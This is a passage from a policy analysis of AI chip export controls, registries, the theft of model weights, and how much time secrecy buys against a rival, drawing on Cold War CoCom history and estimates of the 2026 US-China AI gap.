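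A registry makes large diversions easy to find, because inspectors need to check only a sample. Suppose 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips are missing, as has been alleged of Megaspeed. If inspectors check ten chips chosen at random from the register, they have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.63¹⁰). If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, they would have to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. An owner might try to deceive inspectors with borrowed chips or false serial numbers, so each chip would need a number that is hard to forge.

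Location checks could make some visits unnecessary. A trusted computer sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a computer in Kuala Lumpur can't be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point.

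A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but officials would then notice that it had stopped responding and know something was wrong, months or years sooner than they learned about most Cold War diversions. They still couldn't get the chip back. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, and it may not work on the many chips already in use. Neither a registry nor a location check shows who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent one that was where its owner had said it would be.

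A registry looks worthwhile despite these weaknesses. It would give investigators a reason to look at a company before an informant or a journalist gave them one. It would also make AI chips more like supercomputers, whose makers knew where each machine was.

### Running and training a model with limited chips

Someone who steals a finished model avoids the whole cost of training it. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training data, and developers use many trillions of tokens. Producing one token with the finished model takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. With that many operations, a model that uses a trillion weights per token could produce 250 trillion tokens.

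The table gives rough requirements for a stolen model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips, which takes two standard eight-chip servers. The other rows assume that each chip produces 100 tokens a second running the model, that each conversation uses 50 tokens a second, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training.

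| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Load the model and try it | 16 |
| Hold 1,000 conversations at once | 500 |
| Hold 100,000 conversations at once | 50,000 |
| Hold 1 million conversations at once | 500,000 |
| Carry out the largest known training run in 100 days | 145,000 |

Many models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce the computing power needed to serve large groups. Even the smallest task would still need enough memory to hold all the weights.

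Chip controls can't stop a foreign intelligence service from running a stolen model for a few hundred hackers. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case could support about 3,500 conversations at once, and the threshold for rented computing would allow about 1,500 conversations. Protection against dangers that need only a small team therefore has to come from guarding the weights.

Wider use takes much more computing power. Running a million copies of the model as programmers or researchers would use about 18 percent of all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is available to China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can gather enough chips for its most important projects, but that its limited total supply restricts how many models it can train at once and how widely it can use them. The CIA described Soviet computing in much the same way 40 years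 earlier.

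## How much time containment buys

Secrecy can delay a rival only until the rival develops the technology itself. Published estimates of the Soviet Union's lag behind the West range from about two to 12 years. Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, so the maximum delay from secrecy is much shorter.

### Cold War estimates of the Western lead

Most of the estimates came from the US Defense Department, which pressed for strict controls, or relied partly on its judgements.

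| Source | Estimate | Position of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, 1978 | An American lead of about two to five years, partly due to controls on electronics | Directed the Defense Department's export control work |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Western lead in microelectronics down from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six | Wanted tighter controls |
| The same white paper | Two to five years saved on some weapons research, but little change in the time needed to field a weapon | Wanted tighter controls, but drew on Soviet ministries' own reports |
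| CIA, 1986 | Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind | Doubted that controls explained the gap |
| National Academies, 1991 | Soviet Union at least five to 10 years behind on average in most key technologies, with no reduction in the West's lead | Relied on Defense Department and intelligence estimates |

Mountain's figure, cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, measures a lead that the controls contributed to. Some of that lead would have existed without them, so they may have added less than two years.

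The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed the West's shrinking lead in microelectronics largely to the Western manufacturing equipment that Soviet buyers had acquired. It also reported that Western documents could save up to five years on a weapons project in early research and up to two years on a more advanced one. Soviet engineers saved two years of research on a new generation of fuzes, for example. Yet advanced weapons took about as long as before to reach the armed forces, apparently because Soviet designers used the time they saved to attempt more complicated weapons. The savings also came in research and not in production engineering, where Soviet industry was weakest, so they can't simply be subtracted from the West's lead.

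The National Academies compared the United States and the Soviet Union in 20 areas of military technology. The United States was ahead in 15 of them in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. The count is good evidence that the American lead had not collapsed, but it is too crude to show that the lead had grown, because the two lists differ. One of the two areas the United States gained was power sources, which meant mobile power in 1986 and pulse power in 1990. The 1990 list also left out nuclear warheads, in which the two countries had been equal, and divided materials into aerospace and armour. The Soviet Union had meanwhile moved ahead in armour and conventional warheads.

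### Why the estimates conflict

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A country can be many years behind in mass-producing chips, a few years behind in the best chip its engineers can copy, and level in the tanks it gives its army. In 1985 the Pentagon thought Soviet technology for tanks, artillery and surface-to-air missiles was roughly equal to the West's or slightly better. The National Academies treated weapons in service separately from the technology behind them, because the Soviet Union put so much effort into producing military hardware.

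The white paper claimed that the Soviet Union had recently narrowed the lead in nearly all key technologies, while the National Academies found that Soviet collection had not reduced it. Both could be right if the lead shrank in the early 1980s and recovered by 1990. The white paper did predict that Soviet engineers would find newer chips harder to copy and that the gap in microelectronics would widen again. But the recovery would have to have been large and to have happened within about five years.

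Even estimates for similar dates disagree. Mountain put the American lead at two to five years in 1978, but the white paper gave a lead of 10 to 12 years for a period only a few years earlier. In 1985 the Pentagon put the microelectronics lead at four to six years, and a year later the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. Electronics is a broader field than chipmaking, which may explain part of the difference. Still, these estimates could easily be wrong by several years, and the controls may have added only a few years to the lead.

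The Pentagon could cite a large lead as evidence that controls worked, or a shrinking lead as evidence that they needed to be tighter. This doesn't make the figures false, but the department had little reason to look for evidence that controls made no difference.

### Separating the controls from Soviet inefficiency

Measuring what the controls achieved would require knowing how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without them. It would certainly have been behind, because its factory managers had little to gain from new technology and could miss their production quotas while installing it.

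The economist Philip Hanson found that an influx of Western plants left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on more imports instead of making it self-sufficient. In one case, Soviet plant managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. More Western chipmaking equipment might not have closed the gap in electronics either. The historian Chris Miller argues that by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production plant and equipped their own, Western companies had moved on to something better.

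The two causes also affected each other, so nobody can simply divide the lag between them. A factory that can't get spare parts because of an embargo will look inefficient, and an inefficient factory needs more imports, so the embargo may hurt it more. But denying an export license for a machine does no harm to an industry that would have left the machine unused.

### Whether CoCom worked

Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, because it helped delay Soviet progress. CIA economists were more doubtful. Merton quotes one of them, James Noren, who wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls. The United States often failed to persuade other countries to adopt them, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. But the CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had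 helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. This suggests that stricter enforcement would have slowed Soviet progress.

Merton suggests that the strongest indirect evidence for the controls is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. But Soviet leaders would have had reason to object even if the controls had only forced them to pay smugglers more for the same machines.

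In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno accept that controls plausibly helped when the allies coordinated them well, but think the Soviet economic system did more to preserve the Western lead. Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but later in the same essay they say its results were mixed even in nearly ideal conditions. They don't estimate how much delay CoCom caused.

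These writers disagree less than they seem to. None thinks CoCom kept most of the important technology from the Soviet Union, and several accept that it caused some delay. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021), which reviews decades of research, also describes export controls as a way to delay an adversary rather than a permanent solution. The evidence is consistent with a delay of a few years in electronics and computing, where the controls were tightest, but it doesn't rule out a much shorter one.

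### A simple model of delay

A rival can develop a capability itself, or it can take the capability and learn to use it. It succeeds at the earlier of two dates:

Date the rival has the capability = the earlier of D and L + A

D is the time the rival needs to develop the capability on its own, L is the time until a leak, and A is the time the rival needs to absorb what leaked. All three start on the day the leading country has the capability.

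A rival might need six years to develop a machine on its own, or two years to absorb a stolen design. These numbers are illustrative, but they resemble the Cold War estimates. If the design leaks at once, the rival has the machine after two years. If security delays the leak by three years, the rival has the machine after five, a gain of three years. A four-year delay gains four years. Any longer delay gains nothing more, because the rival will have developed its own machine after six years.

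If a rival could match an AI model in eight months, perfect secrecy would make it wait that long. Eight months is about the gap that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured in May 2026. Absorption takes almost no time if the rival already has suitable chips, so it could use a model stolen on the first day almost immediately.

| How long security delays the leak | Time gained for the machine | Time gained for the AI model |
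|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 years | 3 years | 8 months |
| 4 years | 4 years | 8 months |
| Forever | 4 years | 8 months |

Secrecy can gain at most D minus A. It gains less when absorption is slow, because a theft would have helped less. For example, the Soviet shortage of uranium limited how much time better security at Los Alamos could have gained. A weight file needs hardly any absorption, so a theft erases almost all of the owner's lead, though that lead is short.

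The delays from keeping successive models secret don't accumulate. If an American company keeps three models in a row secret, its rival is still eight months behind after the third, not 24. If the company stops improving its models, the rival catches up in eight months however good the security is.

Some states could never train a frontier model but could download one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Keeping a typical closed model's weights secret therefore delays such a state by about four months. The delay may be much longer if no developer publishes a model with the particular skill the state wants.

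The formula treats a leak as all or nothing. A rival might instead steal only a description of how the developer trained the model. That would shorten D, but the rival would still have to train its own model.

### Adding up the chances of a leak

Suppose that in any year hackers have a 20 percent chance of stealing a company's weights, and a dishonest employee and someone working through a supplier each have a 10 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative. If the three routes are independent, the weights have a 65 percent chance of staying secret for one year (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 27 percent chance for three years (0.65³).

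If the company closes the supplier route completely, these chances rise to 72 percent and 37 percent. The improvement gains time only if the leak would have come early enough to help the rival. The average time before the rival has the capability is:

Average time = A + (1 − s^(D − A)) ÷ (−ln s)

Here s is the chance of keeping the secret for a year, ln is the natural logarithm, and D and A are in years. The formula assumes that a leak is equally likely at any time of year. The formula gives very different results for the machine and the AI model.

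| Measure | All three routes open | Supplier route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of secrecy for one year | 65 percent | 72 percent |
| Chance of secrecy for three years | 27 percent | 37 percent |
| Average time before the rival has the machine | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Average time before the rival has the AI model | 6.9 months | 7.2 months |

Closing the route gains about four months on average for the machine, but only about a week for the AI model. The chance that the weights leak within eight months falls from about 25 percent to about 20 percent. The gain can be much larger than average in particular cases, and a company that avoids a theft on the first day gains the full eight months.

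Real routes are rarely independent, since a foreign service might bribe an employee to help its hackers. In an extreme case, the employee and supplier routes would succeed only in years when the hackers succeeded anyway. The weights would then have an 80 percent chance of staying secret for one year and a 51 percent chance for three years. These odds are better than with independent routes, but closing the supplier route alone would not improve them.

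Attackers can also switch routes. If closing the supplier route led them to put more effort into hacking, and this raised their yearly chance of hacking successfully from 20 to 28 percent, the chance of secrecy for a year would fall back to 65 percent. The company would have spent money on security without gaining any time. Soviet buyers similarly turned to smugglers after Western governments restricted silicon sales.

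A company's chances of keeping its weights secret in different years may be linked, because a company with poor security one year will probably have poor security the next. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have a 90 percent or a 40 percent chance of keeping its weights secret each year. The average chance for one year is 65 percent. The chance for three years is about 40 percent, rather than the 27 percent it would be if the years were independent, because a company with the 90 percent chance is likely to last that long.

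### The gap between American and Chinese models

Researchers measure the current gap between American and Chinese models in months or as a difference in test scores. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match American scores. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five subjects, including mathematics, software engineering and hacking. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen in advance.

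Other measures compare scores directly. Caixin Global (2026) reported one from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the gap as small, published a third in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The most recent scores are in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") by Qi (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur.

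| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and leading American models since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About eight months |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Top models | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Top models | 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models | About 3 percent |
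| Qi, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65, or 28 percent |

A percentage gap between two models' scores is a poor guide to the time between them, because it depends on how the test's designers set the scale. One of the leading models of December 2025 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index, so an 8-point gap is only about 5 percent. But Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. A 5 percent gap can therefore be as long as the average gap that Epoch AI measured in months.

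Even estimates in months depend on the method, because companies release models in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes the problem. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in June, and a Chinese model scores 153 in September. The gap is eight months if counted from the January model and three if counted from the June model. A straight line between the two American scores gives about five and a half months. The writer prefers to fit lines like this, which seems sensible, although the result then depends on how smooth progress really is.

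The December scores show a much larger gap than those from earlier in the year, but they come from a different version of the test. In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world under the old version and 12th under the new one. Qi thinks the new test reveals a gap that the old one missed, because it puts more weight on long and difficult work. That is plausible, particularly since developers can't train on private questions. The change in rank doesn't show that the gap grew that autumn, because the model was the same under both versions.

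A reasonable estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is about seven or eight months, although anything from four months to about nine would fit the evidence. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Open-weight models may be closer, since Raschka's comparison put the best of them about three months behind closed ones in early December.

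All these comparisons cover released models. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches the model eight months after its release, the full gap is 11 months. Someone who stole the weights on the first day of internal use would gain all 11 months.

### What would lengthen or shorten the delay

Making it harder for a rival to build its own model raises the limit on how much time secrecy can gain. The historian Tor Egil Førland, whose work Kline and Hwang summarise, argued that the most strategic item to withhold is the one that costs the importing country relatively the most to make itself. In AI today, that item is probably the advanced chip rather than any single model. Chip controls can lengthen D by leaving the rival less compute for training and experiments.

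Stopping distillation could also lengthen D. Qi argues that American companies are trying to limit how their models' abilities spread, which forces Chinese companies to rely more on their own data, compute and training methods. Ahmed links the possible nine-month gap to export controls, China's less mature chips and a crackdown on distillation. How much the crackdown adds to D depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't yet measure.

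Other changes would shorten the delay. A developer might publish a model as good as the closed one, or an engineer might take the training methods to a rival. Lind and Mastanduno also expect controls to weaken over time as the targeted country adapts and the allies lose patience. Strong security may come too late for many models, since even its advocates don't aim to reach level 5 until 2028 or 2029.

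AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen or shorten the delay, depending on who has it. Qi thinks it may now matter more than compute, distillation or efficient engineering. The table starts with a Chinese model 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index and assumes that research normally adds 14 points a year. It then shows what would happen if AI doubled that pace for one side or both. The doubling is illustrative, not a forecast.

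| Whose research speeds up | Gap after one year | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 8 points | 7 months |
| Both sides' | 8 points | 3.4 months |
| Only the leader's | 22 points | 19 months |

If both sides speed up equally, the same gap takes less time to close, so secrecy gains less. If only the leader speeds up, the rival falls further behind and needs more than a year and a half to reach the leader's current level. The usual measure, which is how long ago the leader had the rival's present score, would understate this delay. In the last row, it would give only about nine and a half months.

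A theft would do much more damage in that case. The rival would get a model that it would otherwise need 19 months to match, and could use it to speed up its own research. Stealing an ordinary model mostly saves the time needed to match it, but stealing this one could also shorten the work on every later model. The rival would still need enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model and test the ideas they produced. With only a fraction of the leader's compute, it might gain the 19 months but not keep up afterwards.
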